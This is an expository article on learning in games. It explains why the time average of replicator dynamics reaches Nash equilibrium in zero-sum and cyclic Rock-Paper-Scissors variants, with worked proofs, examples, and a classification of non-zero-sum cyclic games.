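# Time-Averaged Learning in Zero-Sum and Cyclic Games: When Replicator Dynamics and Policy Gradient Reach Nash Equilibrium

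## The games, the learning rules and the time average

Learning in games is the part of game theory about players who adjust their strategies over time towards those with higher payoffs. Evolutionary biologists developed much of its mathematics to describe how types spread through a population. Machine-learning researchers use closely related rules to train programs by self-play, where a program improves by playing against itself. In both settings, the natural question is whether the players reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

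In games like Rock-Paper-Scissors, players who learn through repeated play often do not reach the Nash equilibrium. Their strategies circle it without settling. Under some learning rules, the average of all the strategies they have played so far still approaches the equilibrium, but under others it ends up elsewhere.

### Mixed strategies and equilibrium

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, two players simultaneously pick one of three actions. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A payoff matrix lists these scores, with a row for each of a player's own actions and a column for each of the opponent's. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss, and cyclic, or intransitive, because its actions beat one another in a circle.

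A cyclic game need not be zero-sum. In *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, an introduction for physics students, Zhou (2016) gives each player *a* for a win, 0 for a loss and 1 for a tie. When *a* = 2, the two scores always add up to 2, and subtracting 1 from every score makes the game zero-sum. For any other *a*, the players' combined score in a tie differs from their combined score in a decided round, so the game is cyclic but not zero-sum.

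In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays the same action loses every round to an opponent who plays the action that beats it. Dropping just one action is also a mistake. If a player mixes only rock and scissors, for example, an opponent who always plays rock never loses and sometimes wins. A careful player therefore uses all three actions at random. A mixed strategy is a probability for each available action, written x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) for rock, paper and scissors. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, a mixed strategy is called a "policy". The same numbers can also describe a large population in which each individual always plays one action, and x₁ is then the fraction who play rock.

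A best reply to a strategy is one that earns the most against it, and at a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent plays each action a third of the time, every action wins, loses and ties equally often and so earns 0 on average. The strategy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is therefore a best reply to itself, and two players who both use it are at equilibrium. Always playing rock is also a best reply to it, but the opponent would then have a reason to switch to paper.

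Both players here have the same actions and the same payoffs, so the game is symmetric, and a single strategy p is called an equilibrium if it is a best reply to itself. An equilibrium is interior if it gives every action positive probability. Against an interior equilibrium all actions earn the same, because if paper earned more than rock, a player could gain by moving probability from rock to paper. This makes interior equilibria easy to find. Setting all the payoffs equal gives a system of linear equations, which has at most one solution except in special cases (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*).

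### Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors is a poor test of a learning rule because any rule that treats the three actions alike and runs in closed loops around the centre will, by symmetry alone, have its average there. Telling rules apart requires a lopsided game. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) uses one in which rock's win over scissors is worth ν and the other two wins are still worth 1. The entries below are the payoffs to the player choosing the row; the other player receives the negative.

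| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | ν |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −ν | 1 | 0 |

Against a strategy (x₁, x₂, x₃), rock earns νx₃ − x₂, paper earns x₁ − x₃ and scissors earns x₂ − νx₁. At an interior equilibrium the three are equal. Their common value must be zero, because a strategy that plays against itself wins on average exactly as much as it loses. Paper's payoff then gives x₁ = x₃, and rock's gives x₂ = νx₃. (The equation for scissors adds nothing new.) The probabilities sum to one, so x₁(1 + ν + 1) = 1, and

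p = (1, ν, 1)/(ν + 2).

For ν = 3 the equilibrium is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Against it, rock earns 3 × 0.2 − 0.6 = 0, paper earns 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 and scissors earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.2 = 0, so all three payoffs are equal, as an interior equilibrium requires.

Rock has the big win, but paper gets most of the play because an equilibrium mixture must leave the opponent with nothing to exploit. Against a player who uses equal thirds with ν = 3, an opponent who plays rock earns (3 − 1)/3, or two thirds of a point per round. The player can remove this advantage by using more paper, which beats rock, and less scissors, which loses to it. When the player uses paper three times as often as scissors, the opponent's occasional large wins with rock exactly cancel the frequent small losses.

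Ecologists know the same effect from cyclic food chains. In their survey *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth find that a species' equilibrium share is proportional to how fast its prey invades the next species in the cycle. They explain that if species 1 gets better at eating species 2, species 2 eats less of species 3. Species 3 preys on species 1, so it gains. In payoff terms, if rock beats scissors by *a*, paper beats rock by *b* and scissors beats paper by *c*, the equilibrium shares of rock, paper and scissors are (c, a, b)/(a + b + c).

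The formula also gives the ratios between the payoffs when the equilibrium is known. *α-Rank* (2019), a paper on ranking game-playing programs, includes a biased version of the game with its equilibrium at (1/16, 5/8, 5/16). Rock's win over scissors must therefore be ten times as large as scissors' win over paper, and twice as large as paper's win over rock.

With Hennes and colleagues' matrix, the equilibrium is at the centre of the triangle when ν = 1, although they write ν = 0. At ν = 0, rock and scissors tie and the formula gives (1/2, 0, 1/2), with no paper. This equilibrium is not unique, since always playing scissors is another.

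### Learning as motion in a triangle

A mixed strategy in these games consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so two numbers determine it and it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The corners are always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors, and the center is the strategy that plays each move with probability one third. In the biased game with ν = 3, the equilibrium lies well towards the paper corner.

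A learning rule uses the current strategy and the payoffs to determine how the strategy changes. In continuous time, it assigns a velocity to every point of the triangle, and the learner's strategy moves accordingly from any starting point. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library of games and learning algorithms, includes tools for drawing these velocities as arrows in a phase portrait. Its example is the replicator dynamics, in which the relative growth rate of an action's probability equals the action's payoff minus the average payoff.

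An example shows why the arrows go round without assuming a particular learning rule. If a learner in the ordinary game plays against itself with the strategy (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which is heavy on rock, then rock earns 0, paper earns 0.4 and scissors earns −0.4. Any rule that favours actions with higher payoffs will add paper and remove scissors. Soon the strategy is heavy on paper and scissors earns the most. Once the strategy is heavy on scissors, rock earns the most, and the cycle repeats. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) likewise describes the strategy orbiting the equilibrium in zero-sum self-play under plain gradient ascent, the rule of always moving in the direction that raises one's own payoff fastest.

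A computer runs a learning rule in steps, and each step follows a short straight line where the continuous path would curve. Suppose the continuous path is a circle and each step runs along the tangent for a tenth of the current radius. By Pythagoras, each step multiplies the distance from the centre by √1.01, so after a hundred steps the learner is about 1.6 times as far out as it started. A rule that follows a closed loop in continuous time can therefore spiral outwards when run in steps. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, list earlier results in which step-by-step learners in zero-sum games diverge or fall into a permanent cycle. These learners include versions of multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, which is the step-by-step form of the replicator dynamics.

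The dynamics also depend on how many strategies are changing. In one-population self-play, a single strategy x plays against itself, so the state is one point in a triangle. Two separate learners each have their own strategy and triangle, so the joint state has four dimensions, as in *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game* (2016), where each player's probabilities respond to the other's. If two learners in a symmetric game follow the same rule and start from the same strategy, they receive the same payoffs and stay identical, so one-population self-play is a special case of two learners. If they start from different strategies, their behaviour can be much more complicated. Hofbauer and Sigmund mention chaos in a two-population Rock-Paper-Scissors game, which a continuous path confined to one flat triangle cannot produce.

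### The current strategy and its average over time

The current strategy, or last iterate, is the one a learner plays now. The time average is the mean of all the strategies played from the start up to time T, each moment counting equally:

x̄(T) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ x(t) dt.

For a learner that moves in steps, the time average is the sum of its strategies so far divided by their number. For a long time, economists and game theorists mainly studied this average. According to *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023), interest in the "day-to-day" behaviour of learners grew only recently, when machine-learning systems that train two networks against each other made it a practical concern.

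Human play can also keep cycling even when its time average is close to equilibrium. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 360 students play 300 rounds in groups of six, paired at random each round. Over the whole session, players chose rock 36% of the time on average, paper 33% and scissors 32%, close to the equilibrium of one third each. But the groups kept drifting from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then to slightly too much scissors and back to rock, with an average cycle of very roughly 30 to 60 rounds. The drift was no weaker in the second half of the session.

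A point moving around a circle at a steady speed is always one radius from the centre, but its average position converges to the centre. Over each full lap the point spends equal time at opposite positions, so they cancel in the average. Only the unfinished part of the latest lap does not cancel, and its weight in the average shrinks as T grows. After ten laps the average stays within about a thirtieth of the radius from the centre, and after a hundred laps within about a three-hundredth.

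Suppose instead that the point moves around the same circle but spends three quarters of each lap's time on the right half and one quarter on the left, with a steady speed within each half. The mean position over a half-circle is 2/π of a radius from the centre, about 0.64. The average over each lap is therefore (3/4 − 1/4) × 0.64, or 0.32 of a radius, to the right of the centre. More laps do not reduce this error, because each lap repeats it.

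*Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) constructs a zero-sum game whose payoffs change periodically. The changes only rescale the players' velocity and leave the equilibrium fixed. Under gradient learning, the players return to their starting point after every period, but their time average differs from the equilibrium.

The time average can also fail to converge because the cycles in the players' strategies keep growing. *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash Equilibrium* (2024) again studies payoffs that vary periodically. When the payoffs vary at the same frequency as the players' own cycling, the strategies swing further and further from equilibrium. The latest and widest swings then dominate the average, which circles the equilibrium without converging. When the two frequencies differ, the average converges.

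Both examples need payoffs that change over time, while the games in the triangle have fixed payoffs. In the triangle games, the learning rule determines the timing. The paths are not circles, the learner's speed varies along them, and the equilibrium need not be at the geometric center of the loop. Whether the average reaches the equilibrium depends on how long the learner spends in each part of the loop, and two rules can cycle in the same direction with very different timing.

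### NashConv

Researchers often measure how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium with NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply while the other keeps the same strategy. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Some authors report exploitability, which is half of NashConv in a two-player zero-sum game. The "duality gap" that Fasoulakis and colleagues use for zero-sum games is the same as NashConv.

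In self-play, a player who always plays rock in the ordinary game faces an opponent who does the same. Every round is a tie and both earn 0. Either player could gain 1 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 2.

By symmetry, always-paper and always-scissors in self-play also have a NashConv of 2. A learner could repeatedly play only rock, then only paper, then only scissors, each for the same length of time. Its current strategy would always have a NashConv of 2, but its time average after each full round would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which has a NashConv of 0. It therefore matters a good deal whether a paper plots the NashConv of a learning rule's current strategy or of its time average.

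### The question

In two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, the time average converges to the equilibrium under the replicator dynamics and a family of related rules, as Mertikopoulos and Sandholm proved in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014). Softmax policy gradient adjusts the unrestricted numbers that determine the probabilities to raise the expected payoff. Its equations differ from those of the replicator dynamics by a single factor, but its time average can miss the equilibrium, as Hennes and colleagues found in biased Rock-Paper-Scissors with ν = 3.

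## The replicator dynamics: why average play reaches equilibrium

### The equation

The replicator dynamics began as a model of animal populations. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supposed that each animal plays the same action all its life and passes it to its offspring, and that its payoff from contests sets its rate of reproduction. Let nₐ be the number of animals that play action a and rₐ their growth rate, so that ṅₐ = rₐnₐ, where the dot means rate of change over time. If N is the whole population and xₐ = nₐ/N is the share that plays a, then N grows at the average rate r̄ = Σ xₐrₐ. Differentiating xₐ gives ẋₐ = xₐ(rₐ − r̄).

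Now put payoffs in place of growth rates. If A is the payoff matrix, action a earns (Ax)ₐ against a population with shares x, and the average payoff is x·Ax. This gives the replicator equation:

ẋₐ = xₐ[(Ax)ₐ − x·Ax].

The probability of an action that earns 0.1 more than average grows by about 10% per unit of time, whether the action is common or rare. An action with probability zero stays at zero, so the results below all assume a start that gives every action some probability. Only differences between payoffs matter. Adding one point to every action's payoff against rock does not change the dynamics, because the average payoff rises by the same amount. Zhou's cyclic game with *a* = 2 therefore has exactly the same dynamics as its zero-sum form.

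Sigmund's *A Survey of Replicator Equations* (1984) recounts that geneticists had used the same equation since the 1930s to model the frequencies of gene variants, where the payoff matrix is symmetric. The name "replicator" dates from 1983. The equation also describes individual learners. *Coupled Replicator Equations*, a paper on reinforcement learning with several agents, derives it as the continuous-time limit for simple learners that never forget past rewards.

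### The averaging proof

Take a symmetric zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium p. As in the biased game, a strategy earns nothing against itself, so x·Ax = 0 for every x, and all actions earn zero against p, so Ap = 0. The replicator equation becomes ẋₐ = xₐ(Ax)ₐ. Dividing by xₐ turns the left side into the rate of change of a logarithm:

d/dt log xₐ = (Ax)ₐ.

So the logarithm of rock's probability rises at exactly the rate that rock is currently earning. Add this up from time 0 to time T:

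log xₐ(T) − log xₐ(0) = ∫₀ᵀ (Ax(t))ₐ dt = T·(Ax̄(T))ₐ.

The last equality needs linear payoffs. Rock's payoff in the biased game, νx₃ − x₂, is a weighted sum of probabilities, so the average of rock's payoffs over time is the same number as rock's payoff against the average strategy. A payoff containing x₃² would break this step, because the mean of a square is not the square of the mean. Dividing by T gives

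(Ax̄(T))ₐ = (1/T)·log(xₐ(T)/xₐ(0)).

The right side depends only on where the path started and where it is now. Everything that happened in between has dropped out. If xₐ(T) never falls below some positive number, the logarithm stays bounded while T grows, and the right side goes to zero. Every action then earns nearly zero against the average strategy. When the interior equilibrium is unique, p is the only strategy with that property, so x̄(T) converges to p. (When there are several, the average approaches the set of them.)

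It remains to show that no probability drifts towards zero. Consider the sum

K = Σ pₐ log xₐ,

which weights the logarithm of each current probability by the equilibrium probability. Its rate of change is Σ pₐ(Ax)ₐ = p·Ax. In a symmetric zero-sum game p·Ax = −x·Ap, since what p earns against x is what x loses against p. And Ap = 0. So K never changes. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so no single term of the sum can be lower than the whole, which gives pₐ log xₐ ≥ K and therefore

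xₐ(t) ≥ exp(K/pₐ) at all times.

This step depends most on the equilibrium being interior. If pₐ were zero, action a would drop out of the sum and nothing would keep its probability from approaching zero.

### Who proved it

The averaging argument predates the books usually credited with it. In *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981) take logarithms, integrate and divide by T just as above, for any symmetric game, zero-sum or not. They conclude that if there is a unique interior rest point, the time average of every path that stays away from the boundary converges to it. They remark that an unstable equilibrium can still matter physically as an average, even though no population would settle at it. The second part of their series uses the two-population equations to compute optimal strategies in zero-sum games.

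Hofbauer and Sigmund turned this into textbook theorems. Their 1988 book assumes permanence, meaning that one fixed region inside the triangle eventually captures every path that starts with all actions present, and their 2003 survey restates that version. Zero-sum games are not permanent, because the floor exp(K/pₐ) depends on the starting point and can be arbitrarily low, so the proof for them needs the constant K. According to *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics* (Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat, 2009), the direct proof for zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium is theorem 11.2.6 of Hofbauer and Sigmund's 1998 book, *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*. Akin and Losert had already identified the constant for symmetric zero-sum games in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-sum games* (1984).

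### Why the paths close

With three actions, K also determines the shape of the path. On the triangle, K has a single peak at p and decreases without bound towards the edges, so its contour lines are closed curves around p. The strategy stays on the contour where it started, and it can't stop there because p is the only interior point where the velocity is zero. It therefore returns to its starting point again and again. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, the contours are the curves on which the product x₁x₂x₃ is constant. Hofbauer and Sigmund quote a more general criterion, proved by Zeeman in 1980, that all interior paths of a three-action cyclic game are closed when the determinant of the payoff matrix is zero. Every three-by-three symmetric zero-sum matrix has determinant zero, including the biased one for any ν.

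On a closed path, each probability returns to its starting value after one full lap, so the logarithm on the right side of the averaging formula is zero and the average over the lap is exactly p. The strategy therefore cannot divide its time around the loop in a way that pulls the average away from the equilibrium. If it spent too long in the part of the loop where rock earns money, rock's probability would end the lap higher than it began, and the path would not close.

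With five actions, as in the extended game with lizard and Spock, K only confines the strategy to a three-dimensional surface, and the path need not close. The averaging proof still holds because it doesn't require a closed path.

### The biased game from a uniform start

Take ν = 3, where p = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and start from equal thirds. Then K = −ln 3, and multiplying by five and removing the logarithms gives the equation of the loop:

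x₁·x₂³·x₃ = 1/243.

At the start rock earns 2/3, paper earns 0 and scissors earns −2/3. Rock therefore grows while scissors shrinks, and paper is momentarily still, at the lowest point of its swing. One lap takes about nine units of time. Solving the equation of the loop for the extreme values gives these ranges:

| | Equilibrium | Lowest on the loop | Highest on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
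| **Paper** | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| **Scissors** | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

The swings never get smaller. On every lap, an opponent who plays scissors when paper peaks at 0.83 earns about 0.58 per round.

The same opponent gains almost nothing against the average strategy. With xₐ(0) = 1/3, the averaging formula becomes (Ax̄(T))ₐ = ln(3xₐ(T))/T. Since xₐ(T) is at most 1, no action can earn more than (ln 3)/T against the average. At T = 100, after about eleven laps, this bound is 0.011. NashConv adds both players' gains, so it is at most 0.022 when both play the average strategy.

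The average itself can be followed exactly. The logarithm of the ratio x₁/x₃ changes at the rate at which rock out-earns scissors, which is (3x₃ − x₂) − (x₂ − 3x₁). Since x₁ + x₃ = 1 − x₂, this simplifies to 3 − 5x₂. Integrating and dividing by T gives paper's average share:

x̄₂(T) = 0.6 − ln(x₁(T)/x₃(T))/(5T).

On this loop, neither rock nor scissors is ever more than about 6.2 times as likely as the other, so the error in paper's average share is at most 0.37/T. At T = 100, that average is within 0.004 of 0.6, though paper's current share may be anywhere between 0.33 and 0.83.

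Rearranging the averaging formula shows how a settled average fits together with a strategy that keeps swinging:

xₐ(T) = xₐ(0)·exp(T·(Ax̄(T))ₐ).

The current strategy depends exponentially on the payoffs against the average, multiplied by T. Those payoffs shrink like 1/T, so multiplying them by T keeps the result about the same size. Near T = 100, when paper peaks, paper earns 0.009 against the average and rock earns −0.014. The gap of 0.023, multiplied by 100 and exponentiated, makes paper almost ten times as likely as rock. Hedge applies the same exponential step by step.

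### Two separate learners

Now let two players learn separately, with strategies x and y. Player 1's payoffs are in the matrix A, and Player 2 loses whatever Player 1 wins. Each follows the replicator equation against the other:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay],  ẏⱼ = yⱼ[x·Ay − (xᵀA)ⱼ].

Here (xᵀA)ⱼ is what Player 1 earns when Player 2 plays action j. The average payoff x·Ay no longer vanishes, but it is the same for all of Player 1's actions, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The logarithm of x₁/x₂ therefore grows at the rate (Ay)₁ − (Ay)₂. Integrating and dividing by T as before shows that if the probabilities stay away from zero, all of Player 1's actions come to earn the same against ȳ(T), the average of Player 2's strategy. By the same argument, all of Player 2's actions come to earn the same against Player 1's average strategy. Two strategies that each leave the opponent indifferent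 between all actions form an equilibrium. If the interior equilibrium (p, q) is unique, the two averages converge to p and q.

The constant of motion now has a part for each player:

K = Σ pᵢ log xᵢ + Σ qⱼ log yⱼ.

The first sum changes at the rate p·Ay − x·Ay and the second at the rate x·Ay − x·Aq, so their total changes at the rate p·Ay − x·Aq. At an interior equilibrium, p earns the value of the game against every y, and q concedes that value to every x, so this rate is zero. The total is therefore constant, although one sum can fall while the other rises. The lower bound on each probability follows as before.

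The replicator dynamics also conserve volume in suitable coordinates, even when the game is not zero-sum. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, credits this result to Akin and gives a short proof. The coordinates are the logarithms of each player's probability ratios, uᵢ = log(xᵢ/x₀) and vⱼ = log(yⱼ/y₀), where action 0 is any fixed reference action. The velocity of u depends only on v, and the velocity of v only on u, so the flow has zero divergence and preserves volume. Hofbauer compares the motion to that of a particle in an incompressible fluid.

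In any two-player game, two separate replicator learners cannot have an attracting equilibrium in the interior. If an interior equilibrium attracted all nearby states, a small region of starting points around it would shrink towards a single point and its volume would go to zero, which would violate the conservation law. Pure equilibria can still attract, because the corners and edges lie infinitely far away in the logarithmic coordinates, with unlimited volume near them.

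In zero-sum games, the constant K keeps the players in a bounded region. The flow also preserves volume, so by Poincaré's recurrence theorem, from almost every start the players return arbitrarily close to their starting strategies infinitely often, though not necessarily at regular intervals.

### Chaos with unequal ties

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, showed how irregular the schedule can be. They changed ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors so that in a tie Player 1 gains ε and Player 2 loses ε. The game is still zero-sum, and its only equilibrium is still for both players to choose each move with probability one third. They simulated two replicator learners from 25 starting points. Player 2 always began at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and Player 1 at (0.5, 0.01k, 0.5 − 0.01k) with k running from 1 to 25.

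With ε = 0 the motion was regular, and each path wound round a doughnut-shaped surface without quite repeating. With ε = 0.25 some of these surfaces broke up, and with ε = 0.5 more did. Sato and colleagues tested the irregular paths for chaos by computing Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which neighbouring paths separate, for the first five starting points. Three of the five had clearly positive exponents with ε = 0.25, the largest being 0.049, and four did with ε = 0.5, the largest being 0.062. An exponent of 0.049 means that a small gap between two paths grows by a factor of e about every 20 units of time, so an error of one millionth in the starting strategy makes any forecast useless after roughly 300 units. Regular and chaotic paths are finely interwoven, and one cannot tell beforehand which kind an arbitrary starting point will produce.

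The averages still converge when play is chaotic, because the proof uses only the first and last values of each probability and a positive lower bound on them, which K guarantees. For the start with k = 1, which was chaotic at ε = 0.25, the product of all six probabilities stays constant at about 0.000077. Any five of them multiply to at most 1/108, so no probability ever falls below 0.008. The payoffs of Player 1's three actions against Player 2's average can therefore differ by at most 8.7/T. By T = 1,000 they are within 0.009 of one another, even though by then no one could predict either player's current strategy.

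Sato and colleagues, citing Schuster and colleagues, note that the average payoff along every path also converges to the equilibrium payoff, which here is ε/3 per round for Player 1. Payoffs along the way fluctuate more than at equilibrium, so a risk-averse player would prefer the equilibrium.

They read the result as a warning against assuming that real people learn to play equilibrium strategies. They argue that an opponent who can extrapolate even crudely could predict a regular cycle and profit from it, but would have difficulty predicting a chaotic path. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos. The averaging theorem doesn't apply to that conjecture, because it assumes that both players keep following the replicator equation and that neither starts to forecast.

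### Where the assumptions bite

The proof does not extend to three players. When Player 1 faces two opponents, the payoff generally depends on products such as y₁z₁, the probability that both opponents play their first action. If the opponents both play action 1 half the time and both play action 2 the other half, y₁z₁ averages 1/2, but the product of the averages is 1/4. The time-averaged payoff is therefore no longer the payoff against the average strategies. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat cite a three-player game, found by Plank, in which the result itself fails because a periodic path has a time average that is not an equilibrium.

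Average play can still reach equilibrium with more than two players. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) studies three players in a triangle, each playing ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors against both neighbours. The paths can be chaotic even without unequal ties. But each player's payoff is a sum of two-player payoffs, so it is linear in the opponents' probabilities and contains no products of them. The same integration works, the sum of the logarithms of all nine probabilities is constant, and every player's average play goes to one third on each move.

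Without an interior equilibrium, some probabilities go to zero, and K gives no positive lower bound on them. If Rock-Paper-Scissors has a fourth action that loses one point to each of the others, that action's probability decays exponentially, and its logarithm divided by T tends to −1 instead of zero. This limit is compatible with equilibrium, because −1 is what the fourth action earns against the average, and an equilibrium only requires that unused actions earn no more than used ones. The upper bound (1/T)·log(1/xₐ(0)) on what any action can gain still holds, because it requires only that probabilities do not exceed one. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat use a link with the best-reply dynamics to prove that the averages approach the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game.

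The result also assumes continuous time. Taylor and Jonker noticed that a version with separate generations overshoots. In their example, Rock-Paper-Scissors with a small penalty for ties, the population spirals in to equal thirds in continuous time, but with separate generations equal thirds is not strictly stable, whatever the size of the penalty. Akin and Losert obtained the full result for zero-sum games, which Sigmund summarises: if an interior equilibrium exists, it is unstable in discrete time, and every other path that starts inside the triangle goes to the boundary. K is then no longer constant, and the probabilities no longer have a positive lower bound.

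Hofbauer proposes having the two players update in turn, so that Player 2 responds to the strategy Player 1 has just adopted instead of the previous one. This restores the conservation of volume. In his simulations of a game with two actions per player, the alternating version followed smooth closed curves, as solutions of the continuous equation do.

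## Cyclic games that are not zero-sum

Suppose that a win in Rock-Paper-Scissors gives a payoff of 0.55 and a loss still gives −1. The game is still cyclic, and playing each move with probability 1/3 is still its only equilibrium. But the two players' payoffs now add up to −0.45 in each decided round, so the game is not zero-sum, and the sum K, which kept every probability above a fixed floor in zero-sum games, changes over time. Comparing the replicator dynamics with another learning rule, the best-reply dynamics, helps show where the average goes in such games.

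### A softened best reply to the past

Under the best-reply dynamics, the strategy z moves straight towards a best reply b to itself:

ż = b − z.

In one model, a few players in a large population switch at every moment to the best reply to what everyone is doing. If paper is the best reply, the population's mix of actions moves in a straight line toward the paper corner until scissors does as well as paper, and then it turns. Best-reply players can take up an action that nobody has used so far, which replicator learners never do.

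Researchers had noticed that in many games the time average of the replicator dynamics ends up in the same place as the best-reply path, even though the paths of the two rules look quite different. Hofbauer and colleagues explained why in a 2009 paper.

Their argument starts from the ratio of two probabilities. In the replicator equation the average payoff cancels from this ratio, so log(xₐ/x_b) grows at the rate (Ax)ₐ − (Ax)_b in any symmetric two-player game. Integrating from a uniform start, with linear payoffs as before, gives

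xₐ(T) = exp(T·(Ax̄(T))ₐ) / Σ_b exp(T·(Ax̄(T))_b).

In a zero-sum game the denominator is constant, which gives the simpler formula used for the biased game. In either case, the strategy at time T depends on the past only through the average x̄(T).

The same expression solves a maximisation problem. A best reply to x̄ is a strategy y that maximises the payoff y·Ax̄. Now add a small bonus for spreading probability over several actions, and maximise

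y·Ax̄ − η Σ yₐ log yₐ.

The solution is the formula above with T replaced by 1/η, so the replicator's current strategy is a softened best reply to its own past average, with softening η = 1/T. If paper earns 0.05 more than rock against that past average, paper is 2.7 times as likely as rock at T = 20, about 150 times at T = 100 and about 22,000 times at T = 200. Hofbauer and colleagues also bound the error. At T = 100, any action that earns at least 0.034 less than the best one has a probability of at most 0.034, and at T = 1,000 both numbers fall to 0.005. An uneven start changes the payoffs in the formula by terms of size 1/T, which shrink as T grows.

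The average itself always moves towards the current strategy, and more slowly as the past gets longer:

dx̄/dT = (x(T) − x̄(T))/T.

Since x(T) is nearly a best reply to x̄(T), the time average nearly follows the best-reply dynamics, slowed by a factor of T. Measuring time by s = log T removes this factor. One unit of best-reply time then takes the replicator from T = 100 to T = 272, or from T = 1,000 to T = 2,718.

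The average is nearly a best-reply path, with errors that vanish. To work out its long-run behavior, Hofbauer and colleagues used a general theorem that Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin had published in 2005. The theorem describes the limit set of the average, which contains every point that the average keeps returning to arbitrarily closely. A best-reply path runs through each of these points and stays in the set forever, forwards and backwards in time. You can also get from any point in the set to any other by following long stretches of best-reply path inside the set, with arbitrarily small jumps between them. In small games, few sets meet these conditions.

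For instance, if the average converges, its limit set is a single point, and a best-reply path must be able to stay there, which is possible only if the point is a best reply to itself. So in a two-player game, if the replicator's average converges from an interior start, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee that the average converges.

In zero-sum games, the time average approaches the set of equilibria because every best-reply path does. The symmetric case has a short proof. Let V(z) be the highest payoff that any action earns against z. A strategy earns zero against itself, so V is never negative, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. While z moves towards a best reply b, V changes at the rate b·A(b − z) = 0 − V, so V decays like e⁻ˢ. Since s = log T, this is 1/T, the same rate as the bound (ln 3)/T for the biased game. The argument does not require an interior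 equilibrium.

### Wins against losses

In a general cyclic game with three actions, each action can have its own win and its own loss. Subtracting a constant from each column sets the ties to zero. Hofbauer and Sigmund classify all of these games by comparing the product of the three wins with the product of the three losses, and Zeeman's 1980 result on closed paths is one case of this classification. The difference between the two products is the determinant of the payoff matrix.

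| Product of wins compared with product of losses | Current strategy | Time average |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | Spirals in to the equilibrium | Converges to the equilibrium |
| Equal | Circles on closed loops | Converges to the equilibrium |
| Smaller | Spirals out to the edge of the triangle | Keeps moving round a smaller triangle inside |

Every zero-sum version belongs in the middle row because its determinant is zero. A game with wins of 4, 1 and 1 and losses of 2, 2 and 1 also belongs there, and its time average converges even though the game is not zero-sum.

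Zhou's game gives *a* for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Subtracting 1 from every payoff turns it into a game with wins of *a* − 1 and losses of 1. Its paths spiral inwards when *a* is above 2, form closed loops when *a* is 2, and spiral outwards when *a* is below 2. Taylor and Jonker's penalty for ties has the same effect as raising every win and reducing every loss by the size of the penalty, so their population spirals inwards.

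When all three wins equal w and all three losses equal 1, the classification takes one line of algebra. The replicator equation gives

d/dt log(x₁x₂x₃) = (w − 1)·[1 − 3(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁)].

The bracket is zero at the centre, where x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1/3, and positive everywhere else. If w is above 1, the product x₁x₂x₃ rises towards its maximum at the centre. If w is below 1, the product falls towards zero and the strategy approaches the edge. If w = 1, the product is constant.

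The results above concern self-play with one population. Two separate learners behave differently because their dynamics conserve volume, so no interior equilibrium can attract them. Near the centre, each learner's deviation from equilibrium changes at a rate equal to M times the other's deviation. The sum of the two deviations therefore follows M, as in self-play, while their difference follows −M. When wins exceed losses, the sum shrinks but any difference grows, and when losses exceed wins, the reverse happens. Self-play can therefore converge in a game where two learners with slightly different starting strategies drift away from the equilibrium.

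### A win of 0.55 and a loss of 1

Hofbauer and Sigmund illustrate the bottom row of the table with the game from the start of this section. At equilibrium a player earns (0.55 − 1)/3 = −0.15 per round. The replicator's path spirals outwards and gets closer and closer to the three corners, where nearly everyone plays the same action and ties.

When nearly everyone plays rock, paper earns 0.55 and scissors earns −1, so paper's share grows like e^(0.55t) and scissors' share shrinks like e^(−t). After a stay of length t near the rock corner, paper takes over and scissors' share is about e^(−t). Near the paper corner, that share grows at rate 0.55, so it takes about t/0.55 to become large again. Each stay therefore lasts about 1.82 times as long as the one before. If the first stay lasts 10 units of time, the next ones last about 18, 33, 60 and 109. The moves between corners take roughly constant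 time, so they soon become negligible compared with the stays.

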